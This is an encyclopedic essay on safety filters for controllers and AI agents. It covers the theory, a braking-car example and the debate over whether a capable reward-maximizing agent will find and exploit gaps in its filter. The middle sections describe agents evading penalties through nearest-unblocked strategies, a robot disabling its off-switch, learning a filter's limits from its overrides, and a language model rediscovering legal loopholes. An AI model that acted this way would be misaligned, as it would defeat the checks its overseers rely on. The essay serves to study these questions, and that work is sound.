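# Whether a capable AI agent can find and exploit the gaps in its own safety filter

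## What a safety filter is and what it guarantees

A safety filter sits between the part of a machine that chooses actions and the part that carries them out. It checks each proposed action, passes those it finds safe and replaces the rest. Engineers have put such filters on aircraft, road vehicles, walking robots and spacecraft, often under the name run time assurance. Interest in them has grown with machine learning. A controller trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward, is usually too complex to verify directly, but a filter may be simple enough. Some researchers now propose filters for AI systems that act through conversation or software as well. Researchers disagree about whether a filter still protects when the agent behind it is very capable and would collect more reward by getting past it. Much of that dispute is about what exactly a filter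 guarantees.

The agent whose commands are filtered can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot in an F-16 who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its filter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the jets had carried since autumn 2014, detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The same architecture works whether the commands come from a pilot, a conventional controller or a neural network.

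### States, actions and failures

The theory describes a system that changes over time. Its *state*, written s, is a list of variables that suffices to predict its behaviour: for a car on a straight road, position and speed. The *action* u is whatever the machine can set at each control cycle, such as steering angle or braking force, within the limits of its hardware. The *disturbance* d covers every influence on the system other than the filtered action. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, count wind, motor wear, sensor noise and the plain inaccuracy of the model among disturbances, and robust guarantees assume that all of this together stays within a stated bound. The *dynamics* tie the three together:

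next state = f(s, u, d)

A filter needs some version of this rule to predict anything. That version is its *world model*, whether an engineer wrote it by hand or a program learned it from data.

The designer then names the *failure set*, the states that the system must never reach. For a self-driving car, these might be all states in which it has left the highway, and for a drone, all those in which it has hit something. A system can be outside the failure set now but unable to avoid entering it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet but can do nothing to prevent the crash.

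So the filter has to protect a region smaller than the set of all non-failure states. A *controlled-invariant safe set* is a set of non-failure states in each of which some available action keeps the system inside the set for every disturbance within the bound. The same is true of the next state the system reaches, so a property that can be checked one step at a time gives safety for all time.

It is usually easy to find some controlled-invariant safe set, but harder to find one large enough to work in. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the set of resting positions qualifies, because a vacuum that never moves will never bump into anything. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp because they could not find a merge onto the highway they could certify as safe. The theory therefore gives special attention to the largest controlled-invariant safe set, which contains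 every state from which safety is still possible.

Two grades of filter follow. A *valid filter* never lets the real system leave a controlled-invariant safe set, though it may block more than it needs to. A *perfect filter* is a valid filter for the largest such set, and it changes an action only when the action would leave that set. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, write the second idea as two conditions, which must hold at every state in the largest safe set:

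- whatever action goes in, the action that comes out keeps the system in the set;
- an action that already keeps the system in the set comes out unchanged.

Hsu and colleagues prove that a perfect filter exists in principle, but add that nobody can compute it in reasonable time for most robots of practical interest. Designers of working filters aim for the first grade and get as close to the second as they can.

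### The check at each control cycle

Two controllers meet in a filtered system. The *task policy* proposes actions in pursuit of its reward or goal, before any filtering. The *fallback policy* is the controller that the filter uses when it overrides the task policy, such as full braking, and it serves safety alone. At each control cycle, many times a second in most robots, the following happens:

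1. The filter reads the current state from the sensors.
2. The task policy proposes an action.
3. A component called the monitor uses the world model to predict where that action would leave the system, under the worst disturbance within the bound.
4. The monitor checks whether the predicted state lies in the safe set, which amounts to checking whether the fallback policy could still keep the system safe from there.
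5. If so, the action goes through unchanged. If not, the filter substitutes the fallback action, or in some designs the nearest action that passes the check.

Take a car driving straight at a wall, x metres away, at a speed of v metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by at most 5 m/s². Leave out all disturbances. The failure set consists of the states with x below zero, so a car that stops with its bumper just touching the wall counts as safe. Under full braking the car comes to rest after v/5 seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, and it therefore covers v²/(2·5) metres. The car is safe exactly when

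x ≥ v²/(2·5)

which is 10 m at 10 m/s and 40 m at 20 m/s. Doubling the speed quadruples the distance.

These states form a controlled-invariant safe set. When the car brakes fully, the remaining road and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the margin x − v²/10 stays constant until the car stops. This is also the largest such set, because the car cannot stop in a shorter distance. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same region for a braking limit of 1 instead of 5.

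Suppose the filter now runs once every half-second, and the car is 52 m from the wall, moving at 20 m/s. The car's margin is 12 m.

| Action over the next half-second | Distance left afterwards | Speed afterwards | Distance needed to stop | Filter's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 42 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | Passes it |
| Accelerate at 4 m/s² | 41.5 m | 22 m/s | 48.4 m | Overrides it |
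| Brake at 5 m/s² (fallback policy) | 42.6 m | 17.5 m/s | 30.6 m | Applies it in place of the acceleration |

Neither of the first two commands would make the car hit the wall within the half-second. The filter rejects the second because it would leave the car moving at 22 m/s with 41.5 m of road, which isn't enough to stop. If the task policy keeps commanding constant speed, the filter passes the first such command and overrides the next, at 42 m, because holding 20 m/s for another half-second would leave 32 m, and the car needs 40 m to stop.

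The fallback action is always available when the filter needs it, because the monitor passed the previous action only after establishing that full braking would work from the resulting state. Each cycle therefore ends in a recoverable state, provided the system starts in a safe one.

### Three ways to build the monitor

A schoolbook formula gives the answer for the car. Most systems have no such formula, and the main types of filter differ in what they use instead.

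The oldest route computes a *safety value function* in advance. The designer first picks a margin function g(s), which is negative inside the failure set and otherwise measures the distance to it. The value V(s) is then the smallest margin that the system will ever see from s onward, if the controller always acts for safety and the disturbance always does its worst. It satisfies

V(s) = min { g(s), max over u of min over d of V(f(s, u, d)) }

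The worst margin from a state s, V(s), is the smaller of the current margin and the worst margin from the next state, assuming the safest action against the most harmful disturbance. Control theorists treat this as a game. A computer solves the equation backward in time over a grid of states. The states with V(s) ≥ 0 form the largest controlled-invariant safe set, and the action that maximizes the worst margin is the best fallback. At run time, the monitor looks up V at the predicted next state and allows the action if V is not negative. For the braking car, V is x − v²/10, the distance from the wall at which the car would stop.

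Up to numerical error this gives a perfect filter, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. Neural networks that approximate V have since extended the method to walking robots and high-speed racing, though the solution is no longer exact. A filter that switches abruptly between the task policy and the fallback also makes the controls chatter when the task policy keeps steering the system toward the edge of the set.

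*Control barrier functions* soften that switch. A control barrier function h(s) is non-negative exactly on some safe set, usually smaller than the largest one, and at every state in the set some available action must satisfy

∇h(s) · f(s, u) ≥ −α(h(s))

Here f gives the rate of change of the state in continuous time, with disturbances left out, so the left side is the rate at which h changes under action u. The function α is increasing and zero at zero; a constant multiple of h will do. The inequality thus caps how fast the system may approach the edge. Far inside the set h may fall quickly, and on the edge, where h is zero, it may not fall at all. The filter then solves a small optimization problem at each cycle:

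choose u to minimize ‖u − u_task‖², subject to ∇h(s) · f(s, u) ≥ −α(h(s))

The filter outputs the permitted action closest to u_task, the action the task policy proposed. When the dynamics are linear in the action, finding it is a quadratic program that a computer can solve very fast. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an explicit solution, in which the correction is zero when the proposed action already satisfies the inequality and otherwise just large enough to satisfy it.

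Hsu and colleagues point out that a value function that is smooth enough is also a control barrier function, so the car can use h = x − v²/10. With α(h) = h, per second, the inequality becomes u ≤ 5h/v − 5, where u is the car's acceleration. At 20 m/s and 60 m from the wall, h is 20 and the limit on u is zero, so the car may hold its speed but not increase it. At the same speed and 52 m, the limit is −2, so the filter brakes gently, while the switching filter would not yet intervene. At 40 m, the edge of the set, the limit reaches −5, which is full braking. The ride is smoother than with the switching filter but slightly slower.

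The hard part is finding h, especially when the actuators have limits, and there is no general method for doing so. The filter's correction can also keep the system from completing its task. Mestres and colleagues show that a filtered system can stay safe but get stuck at a point on the edge of the safe set where the filter's correction cancels the task policy's push, even when the task policy alone would have reached its goal from any starting point.

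*Forward simulation* needs no precomputed function. The designer supplies a fallback policy and a small set of states already known to be safe, such as standing still for a car, a holding circle for a fixed-wing aircraft or a stable orbit for a spacecraft. At each cycle, the monitor simulates taking the proposed action for one interval and then following the fallback policy. It accepts the action if the simulated path avoids the failure set and ends in one of the known safe states. If the car at 52 m holds its speed for half a second and then brakes fully, it stops 2 m from the wall, so the filter accepts the action. The filter overrides half a second of acceleration, because even with full braking afterward the car would stop 6.9 m past the wall's face.

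The verdicts match the table because full braking is this car's best fallback. A fallback policy that braked at only 2.5 m/s² would need 80 m to stop from 20 m/s, and a filter built on it would be valid but far from perfect, because it would refuse many safe commands. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) trace much of the over-caution in filters of this kind to the check evaluating the fallback manoeuvre, which means the filter may step in even where the task policy would have stayed safe by itself. One remedy, a method called gatekeeper, searches for the longest time the task policy can run before the fallback takes over and still works, whereas the basic version tests only the next interval.

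A safety filter can also use a search in place of the simulation. Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) did this on a miniature race car in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*. At each step, an optimizer searched for a sequence of steering and drive commands that would keep the car on the track and bring it to a safe region around the centre line. It chose the sequence whose first command was closest to the one requested. The filter therefore left safe requests unchanged and replaced unsafe ones with a nearby command from which the car could still recover.

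In their tutorial *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) compare only the first two families. They say the choice of design depends mostly on whether the system's dynamics can be written as equations and how many variables its state has. For a system with equations and few variables, the grid computation gives the closest approximation to the largest safe set. They prefer learned functions when there are many variables, and recommend using reinforcement learning to approximate V when the system is available only as a black box.

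### The guarantee and its three inputs

All three designs aim to guarantee that the system never enters the failure set, whatever actions the task policy proposes, as long as the system starts inside the safe set, moves as the world model describes and meets only disturbances within the bound. A *certificate* is a proof or statistical statement that this guarantee holds, given the model and its assumptions. Its inputs are a model, a disturbance bound and a failure set, all of which people choose before the system runs.

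The model comes first because every prediction in the loop depends on it. Real systems always deviate somewhat from their models, and Hobbs and colleagues state that safety guarantees derived from a model are invalid once the deviation is significant. The car's filter assumes the car can brake at 5 m/s². If worn brakes deliver less, the formula still gives a stopping distance of 40 m at 20 m/s, but the car needs more than that to stop.

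The usual remedy is to widen the disturbance bound until it covers the likely errors, which shrinks the safe set and makes the filter intervene more often. Some designers replace the bound with a probability distribution and promise only that the system will stay safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Hsu and colleagues note that when δ is above zero, catastrophic failures can happen even if every modelling assumption holds. Either way, the assumptions define what the self-driving industry calls an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. Hsu and colleagues use this idea to answer the complaint that safety guarantees amount to a promise of "absolute safety". Such a guarantee covers only one class of failure, and only under stated conditions.

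The guarantee also covers only the failures included in the failure set. A filter designed only to keep the car from hitting the wall does not protect a pedestrian on the road. For physical machines, the list of failures is often short and measurable. Failures are harder to list and measure for AI that deals with people, to which *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) extends the scheme. In one of the paper's examples, a child asks a chatbot for help with food. The chatbot's action is a sentence, the disturbance is what the child does next, and the failure is a metal bowl in the microwave. The paper's theorem has the same form as the guarantee for the car, with a learned world model and a bound on the expected human actions. But a chatbot may have no way to detect that it has harmed someone, so the theorem protects only against states in which the AI itself assesses that a failure may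 have occurred, and not against harm that this assessment misses.

A *gap* is an unsafe state or action that the filter accepts. The idealized car has no gaps because its formula matches the physics exactly. In a real system, an error in any of the three inputs or an approximation in the monitor can create a gap, and the certificate alone does not show where it is.

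## The argument that a capable agent will find the gaps in its filter

A gap in a safety filter does no harm until the system reaches it. Wind, worn parts and an unconscious pilot don't steer the system toward gaps, so engineers who worry about these can hope it never reaches a small one. Critics of safety filters argue that engineers can't hope for this when the task policy is a capable agent pursuing a reward.

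The argument is old but seems to have no canonical statement. In 2011 a contributor to the forum LessWrong asked, in *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?*, where to find the standard rebuttal to controlling an AI with built-in rules, having skimmed the likeliest essays without success. One reply was that a machine built to maximize utility would treat every rule restricting it as an obstacle to overcome. The full case draws on control theory, essays on AI safety and writing about computer security. In its strongest form it has five premises:

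1. A filter's guarantee assumes disturbances within a bound, and designers set that bound with nature or an outside adversary in mind.
2. The filtered agent is neither. It optimizes for reward, and therefore against whatever blocks the reward.
3. Every practical filter has gaps.
4. The actions a filter blocks are often the rewarding ones, so rewarding gaps tend to lie close to them.
5. A stronger optimizer finds those gaps more reliably.

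If all five hold, a filter that worked with a weak agent can fail with a strong one without being changed, and nothing in its certificate will indicate the risk.

The premise about disturbances is an inference from the definitions in Hsu and colleagues and in Bajcsy and Fisac. These definitions cover nature, model error and other people, but not the task policy. The filter handles the task policy separately by checking each of its actions.

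The computer scientist Stuart Russell is among those who argue that an agent optimizes against obstacles. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to defend in advance against any interference with its goal, and an override is one form of interference.

People who build learned filters concede that they have gaps. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a robot's task policy and its filter side by side, contains a lemma about perfect filters but warns that the lemma guarantees nothing about the deployed controller, because a learned filter only approximates a perfect one. The security specialist Schneier writes in *The Coming AI Hackers* that all software has bugs, typically hundreds or thousands in a modern application. However, some bugs can make a filter too strict, which reduces performance without opening a gap. The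 evidence therefore better supports the claim that almost every practical filter has gaps than the claim that every filter does.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

In AI safety, the idea that rewarding gaps lie close to blocked actions is called the *nearest unblocked strategy*. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains it with a story about an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it finds a more effective plan, giving people heroin. The programmers add a 100-point penalty for doing so, and the AI plans to use cocaine instead. They penalize the known drugs one by one, and it starts researching a new one. When they penalize forcing any psychoactive drug on people, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, and later to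 advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily.

After the last of these penalties, the AI goes back to the garbage and all seems well. It then becomes capable enough that nobody can edit its goals against its will. It finds a plan that no penalty covers, which is to alter human brains so they produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

In symbols, the AI in round i maximizes a utility function Uᵢ and arrives at a plan Xᵢ that people dislike. They add a penalty Pᵢ, which gives

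Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ

When new options open up, the best plan under Uᵢ₊₁ is some Xᵢ₊₁ that resembles Xᵢ but differs just enough to escape Pᵢ. The forum post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that the AI attempted the forbidden behaviour because it scored well, so similar behaviours probably score well too. This assumes that reward changes gradually between similar behaviours, which is common but not universal.

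In the braking-car example, the reward can lead the policy into a gap in the filter. Suppose worn brakes deliver only 4.5 m/s² while the filter still assumes 5 m/s². From 20 m/s the car now needs 44.4 m to stop, but the filter accepts any distance of 40 m or more. At that speed, the gap is a 4.4 m strip along the edge of the supposed safe set. A cautious driver who brakes fully from 60 m never enters it. A task policy rewarded for covering ground quickly can enter it without any information about the brakes, because it holds its speed until the filter steps in. If the car starts 52 m from the wall, the filter allows another half-second at constant speed and takes over at 42 m, and the car hits the wall at about 4.7 m/s.

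People find gaps in laws in a similar way. *can we rely on law*, an essay on AI regulation, describes how people in the 1990s got around an export-control limit on computing performance by networking ordinary machines that each fell below the limit.

Arbital lists three conditions for the pattern. The AI has to be searching for whatever serves its goal. The domain has to be too rich for anyone to describe all the plans similar to a blocked one. And the designers must be unable to specify exactly what counts as a good outcome. The problem doesn't arise in tic-tac-toe because the game is small enough for a programmer to check every square. Chess is large, but its rules define a win exactly, so nobody has to keep patching the definition. A filter for a robot with few state variables and a measurable failure set is more like these games than the heroin story, while a filter for an agent that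 deals with people is more like the heroin story.

A commenter on the Arbital entry doubts that anyone would build a system that maximizes a goal minus a list of ad hoc penalties, since the design looks doomed. The entry recommends letting an AI choose among approved kinds of plan, instead of everything not yet forbidden. A filter built on a safe set partly does this, because it passes an action only after establishing that the fallback policy could still recover.

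The forum post instead suggests as a remedy that a robot with separate patches against breaking white, blue and red vases might learn what the patches have in common and stop breaking vases of any color. One commenter adds that a child scolded for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that breaking the others is allowed. This is a good reply when a rule is worded too narrowly, but it doesn't help the braking car, whose filter had the right rule with the wrong number in it.

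### The loophole principle

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) extends the point to prohibitions in general. The logician Moshe Vardi had proposed stopping a coffee-fetching robot from disabling its off-switch by making its goal "fetch the coffee while not disabling your off-switch". Russell answers that the robot could obey to the letter and still keep people from the switch by surrounding it with a piranha-infested moat or zapping anyone who came near. He compares writing such prohibitions to writing tax law without loopholes, which people have tried and failed to do for thousands of years.

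Stuart Russell's *loophole principle* is that if a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring about some condition, humans will generally be unable to write prohibitions that stop it from doing so, or from doing something effectively equivalent. He would rather build a machine that wants to defer to humans.

Russell supports the principle by analogy but does not prove it. The principle also concerns prohibitions on actions, whereas a safety filter rules out states. A filter whose failure set contained every state in which people cannot reach the switch would also block the moat, provided its world model could recognize such states. In the same chapter, Russell hopes for guarantees against capable machines, in the form of theorems that hold "regardless of how smart the components become", but he warns that a theorem is only as good as its assumptions.

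Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested something close to the loophole principle. They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations whose loopholes authorities later closed. For those 32, they removed the later amendments and trained a language model by reinforcement learning to score well under the original rules. They showed the model the rules, the scoring and any patches so far, but did not tell it to look for loopholes. Whenever one of its plans exploited a loophole, the system added a written patch, and any later plan that violated the patch received no reward.

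The trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed. Without retraining, the same model found 43% when prompted repeatedly with its own growing list of patches, and 54% in a single large batch of samples. Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first success but barely changed the total. The researchers continued for 100 rounds in five of the rule systems and collected 12 to 65 distinct loopholes in each. In the drug patent and credit card systems, later plans kept the old mechanism and adapted to the wording of the patches, much as the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument predicts.

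Other results fit the argument less well. On the 40 invented rule systems, which contained planted loopholes, training had no clear advantage, and on the 20 set in fictional worlds it found 52% of the loopholes, compared with 61% for plain sampling. Patching also lowered the pass rate, which had dropped to zero by the hundredth round in four of the five long runs. Each patch was a sentence, with no model of the dynamics or safe set behind it, so the results bear more on lists of prohibitions than on filters that compute an action's consequences.

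### Search without malice

The argument does not assume that the agent resents its filter, though words like "evade" and "loophole" may suggest this. Russell illustrates the point with a toy problem, quoted in the forum post *Fetch The Coffee!* from a debate with Yann LeCun and others. An agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human may switch it off first, with some small probability p, and the agent has a button that disables the human. If the reward for fetching the coffee is 1, the agent can expect 1 − p without pressing the button and 1 after pressing it, so the best plan includes pressing it. If pressing the button causes a delay that reduces the reward by c, the agent does better by pressing it only when p is greater than c. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell similarly explains that a machine would resist being switched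 off because it would otherwise fail to reach its objective, even if it had no wish to stay alive.

With a filter in place of the human, an override is what costs the agent its reward, and a gap does the work of the button. Let A be the set of actions the filter accepts and G the part of A that is in fact unsafe. An agent that maximizes its reward R over A will choose an unsafe action whenever

max of R over G > max of R over the rest of A

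The reward function R doesn't have to refer to the filter, its designers or harm. If the filter's boundary is slightly wrong, a search for the highest reward produces the same choice an enemy of the designers would have made. In *Hacking the Tax Code*, Schneier expects any good machine-learning system to exploit hacks because the rules are its only constraints. Liu and colleagues class such failures under Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once someone optimizes the measure.

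The inequality also limits the argument. When a gap pays less than the best safe action, a perfect optimizer avoids it, while an agent acting at random would sometimes stumble in. So greater capability makes some gaps less dangerous. When a gap does pay more than any safe action, further search makes its discovery more likely. Take a gap that covers one in a million accepted actions, and an agent that draws n actions at random and takes the most rewarding. The chance that it picks the unsafe one is

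1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ

which comes to 0.1% for a thousand draws, 63% for a million and more than 99.99% for ten million. An agent that learns where to look would need fewer.

### How the agent differs from wind

Robust filters already allow for the worst disturbance within the bound, so a gust deliberately aimed at the car could do no more than an unlucky one. An agent's ability to act deliberately, which the wind lacks, matters where the model or the bound is wrong.

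An agent chooses which states to visit, so unlike wind, it can take the car into the 4.4 m strip more often when driving there earns more reward. A task policy rewarded for speed keeps driving at 20 m/s until the filter steps in. At that speed the filter checks once every 10 m, so from nearly half of all starting distances it steps in only when the car is already inside the strip. A thousand hours of safe driving under one policy may therefore be weak evidence about the next policy, which can spend its time in other states. Designers of learned filters face this problem during training. *FAITH* keeps early records of unsafe and near-boundary moves so that its filter does not forget them as the task policy changes.

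An agent that trains behind the filter also learns from each override. Suppose it varies one setting, such as its speed into a bend, and always tries the midpoint of the range that could still contain the filter's limit. After ten tries, it knows the limit to within a thousandth of the original range. But it has to enter a gap and collect the reward there to discover that the limit is in the wrong place.

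Learning from overrides can also make an agent safer. Oh and colleagues point to earlier work in which task policies that did not account for their filter kept attempting unsafe actions. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots train behind the same filter they will have when deployed and learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides, which the paper describes as cooperating with the filter. But an agent can avoid an override either by staying safe or by passing through a gap, so the absence of an override does not show that the agent stayed safe.

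Finally, an agent may change things that the model treats as fixed. The car's filter treats the braking limit as a constant, but a policy that brakes late and hard all day wears the brakes down. Russell compares this to computer security, where attackers have recovered passwords from provably secure systems by listening to the keyboard or measuring voltages on the power line. The proofs had treated the computer as purely digital. He warns that a program that cannot overwrite its own code may still persuade people to do it.

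### Claims open to test

Whether the guarantee covers the agent depends on whether the proof limits the actions the task policy may propose, or only the disturbances and the model. If the proof allows any proposed action, the agent's skill at choosing actions does not weaken the guarantee, and critics have to show that the agent can break one of the other assumptions.

Researchers have to check each filter separately for gaps. For a system with few variables, a computer can compare the states the filter accepts with the true safe set of a trusted model, though only measurements can show that the model fits the machine. For larger systems, researchers can search for counterexamples, but failing to find one does not prove that none exist.

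Researchers can test whether agents find the gaps by putting policies of increasing strength behind a filter with known gaps and counting how often each policy enters them, with random actions as a baseline. If the critics are right, stronger policies will enter the gaps more often wherever doing so yields more reward than the safe alternatives.

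## The reply that a valid filter holds against every policy

The proof behind a safety filter limits the disturbances but not the actions that the task policy may propose. Those proposals are inputs to the filter, not disturbances, and a valid filter turns every possible input into a safe action. Critics are therefore wrong to conclude from the limit on disturbances that the guarantee does not cover the agent.

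### Proof by induction

Write Ω for a controlled-invariant safe set, D for the set of disturbances within the bound, and φ(s, a) for the action that comes out of the filter when the task policy proposes a in state s. The filter has to meet one condition:

f(s, φ(s, a), d) lies in Ω for every s in Ω, every a and every d in D

Suppose the system starts in a state inside Ω. The rest is an induction over control cycles:

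1. At cycle t, the state sₜ lies in Ω, and the task policy proposes some action aₜ.
2. The filter outputs φ(sₜ, aₜ), and the surroundings contribute some disturbance dₜ from D.
3. The next state is f(sₜ, φ(sₜ, aₜ), dₜ), which lies in Ω by the condition above.
4. The same reasoning applies to the next cycle, and so to all later ones.

Since Ω contains no failure states, the system never fails.

No step depends on how the task policy chooses its actions. The policy could compute aₜ from the whole history of the run, a copy of the filter's code or a perfect forecast of the next gust. The condition holds for every pair of a and d, so the system would stay inside Ω even if the policy could coordinate its proposals with the disturbances.

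The braking car shows how little a clever policy can do against a valid filter. At 42 m from the wall and 20 m/s, the filter passes a command only if it brakes at about 3.95 m/s² or harder, and replaces every other command with full braking at 5 m/s². So whatever the policy commands, the car brakes at between 3.95 and 5 m/s², and any rate in that range leaves enough road to stop. A stronger optimizer will pick a more rewarding rate than a weak one, but it can't make the car crash either.

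A critic may object that this is true by definition, since "valid" already means that the system never leaves the set. In a sense it is, but the result is still useful because the condition contains f, φ, D and Ω but no task policy. An engineer can therefore establish that a filter is valid without knowing anything about the agent that will run behind it, whereas tests with one agent can't establish that the filter will hold for another.

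Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the filter gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that changing the controller doesn't require verifying the filter again. They still don't regard a filter as a substitute for having some confidence in the main controller.

The induction works for every filter design, but each design needs its own reason why a safe action is always available. For the miniature race car filter, Tearle and colleagues rely on the plan that the optimizer found one step earlier. That plan ended in a region around the centre line where a simple controller can hold the car indefinitely. Dropping the plan's first step and adding one more step under the simple controller gives a new plan that still satisfies every constraint, so a valid plan always exists. Control theorists call this property recursive feasibility. The team used the filter with a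 human driver and with a neural network trained by imitation.

### A theorem about learning agents

The induction shows that the system stays safe, but not how well an agent can learn or perform behind a filter. Oh and colleagues proved a theorem about both in October 2025. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard description of a reinforcement-learning problem. It consists of states, actions, the probability P of each next state, a reward r for each step and a discount factor γ below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

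Much earlier work on safe learning gives the agent a budget for expected harm, which leaves room for rare catastrophes as long as the average stays low. The theorem uses a stricter problem, the *safety-critical* decision process:

maximize the expected value of Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), subject to Pr[the system never enters the failure set] = 1

The second problem, the *filtered* decision process, has no safety constraint. The agent may propose any action, but a perfect filter φ stands between the proposal and the world:

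P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

The filter looks to the agent like part of the physics. If the agent commands an acceleration toward the wall, the filter makes the car brake instead, and the agent receives the reward for braking.

The theorem makes three claims:

1. Safe learning: whatever sequence of task policies any learning algorithm produces, the filtered system stays in the largest safe set throughout training.
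2. Convergence: an algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes with fixed rules and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
3. Optimality: a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered process, when run through the same filter, is within ε of the best safe policy in the safety-critical process.

It assumes that a perfect filter exists and that the filter, the transition probabilities and the rewards do not change over time. Rewards must be bounded, and every training episode must start inside the largest safe set. It also requires some technical conditions to keep the probabilities well defined.

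The proof of safe learning is the induction above, with "every disturbance within the bound" replaced by "every outcome that the transition probabilities allow". The filtered process is an ordinary decision process with fixed rules and bounded rewards, so existing proofs of convergence apply to it under their usual conditions, such as enough exploration.

For optimality, the argument compares the actions that can actually reach the world. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and turns every other action into a safe one, so the actions that can come out of it are exactly the safe ones. For any estimate V of future reward, this gives

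max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′)] = max over safe a of [r(s, a) + γ E V(s′)]

Here s′ is the state that follows the executed action and E is the expected value. The left side determines the best achievable reward in the filtered process, and the right side does the same for the safety-critical process. Because γ is below 1, each side has only one solution, and the two solutions are equal because the sides are equal.

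When the filter blocks a proposed action, the agent earns only the reward of the action that replaces it. So even if blocked actions are often the rewarding ones, as the critics assume, no policy behind a perfect filter ever receives the reward for an unsafe shortcut, and none can earn more than the best safe policy would.

The optimality claim describes an ideal, since most working filters are at best valid. A system with a valid filter is just as safe as one with an ideal filter, but the agent may get less reward.

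### Two filters in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated benchmark tasks. Their robot had two driven wheels and a free-rolling rear wheel. In the Goal task, it had to reach a fixed target inside a square wall without touching the wall or any of four pillars. In the Circle task, it earned reward for following the edge of a circle as fast as possible while staying inside the wall.

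The robot's sensors produced 72 numbers in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many for a grid computation, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy and an approximate safety value function. They built two filters from these. The *value-based* filter evaluates the learned value function at each step and overrides the task policy when the estimate is too low. The researchers chose its threshold after trying several. The *rollout-based* filter simulates up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, with a near standstill as the known safe state.

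For both filters, the team trained the task policy with soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. One baseline used the same algorithm with no filter and ended the episode at each violation, so the agent lost all later reward. The other was constrained policy optimization, which aims to keep expected violations under a set limit. The team ran each method with five random seeds and compared violations after 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle.

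The rollout-based filter had no violations in either task with any seed. The value-based filter had some, though fewer than either baseline. Constrained policy optimization had the most violations in Goal, and unfiltered soft actor-critic had the most in Circle. The filtered agents earned at least as much reward as the baselines. In Circle, where pursuing reward pushes the robot toward the wall, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and earned the most.

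The filters share their learned parts but use them differently. The value-based filter decides directly from the network's estimate, so it has a gap wherever the network rates a doomed state as safe. The rollout-based filter uses the learned fallback only to propose an escape, which it then checks by simulation. If the fallback is poor, the simulated robot hits something or fails to stop, and the filter refuses the action. Learning errors therefore make the rollout-based filter more cautious but not less safe. It can treat a stopped robot as safe because the walls and pillars don't move.

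That check is only as accurate as the simulation. The robot existed only in a simulator, so the filter could presumably predict its motion using the same physics model the simulator used to move it, an advantage no filter on a real machine has.

The clean record matters less than the proof. The record covers about 1.25 million steps across both tasks. If the steps were independent, this record would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 2.4 per million, but only for policies like the ones tested. Those policies were small networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, so the experiment can't show how a very capable agent would behave. The proof covers such an agent, but only while its conditions hold. Other experiments would have to test strong policies against filters without such a proof.

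### The main controller as an untrusted part

Engineers have long built machines on the assumption that the main controller may do anything. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) describes a way to change a machine's control software safely while the machine is running. In Simplex, an unverified high-performance controller is the task policy, a simple safety controller is the fallback policy, and a decision module is the monitor. Lui Sha generalized the idea in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). As Crenshaw (2008) summarizes it, the combined system keeps the safety of the simple controller and gains the features of the unverified one.

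In the early designs, the main controller was untrusted because it was new or too complex to verify. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) went further and assumed that an attacker had taken it over. The motivation was Stuxnet, a worm that had reprogrammed industrial controllers. In one case, a motor normally ran at 807 to 1,210 Hz, and the worm set it to 1,410 Hz and then to 2 Hz while operators saw readings that looked normal. The adversary in *S3A* is in the same position as the task policy, which contradicts the critics' description of designers as thinking only of nature or an adversary outside the system.

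Such an adversary can do more than propose bad actions. According to *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018), *Simplex* designs from the late 1990s and early 2000s often ran all three parts on one processor under one operating system. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the safety argument holds only if the safety controller and the decision module run correctly in every control cycle, so an operating-system fault that crashes either of them leaves the machine unprotected. Code that controls the operating system could presumably cause such a crash on purpose.

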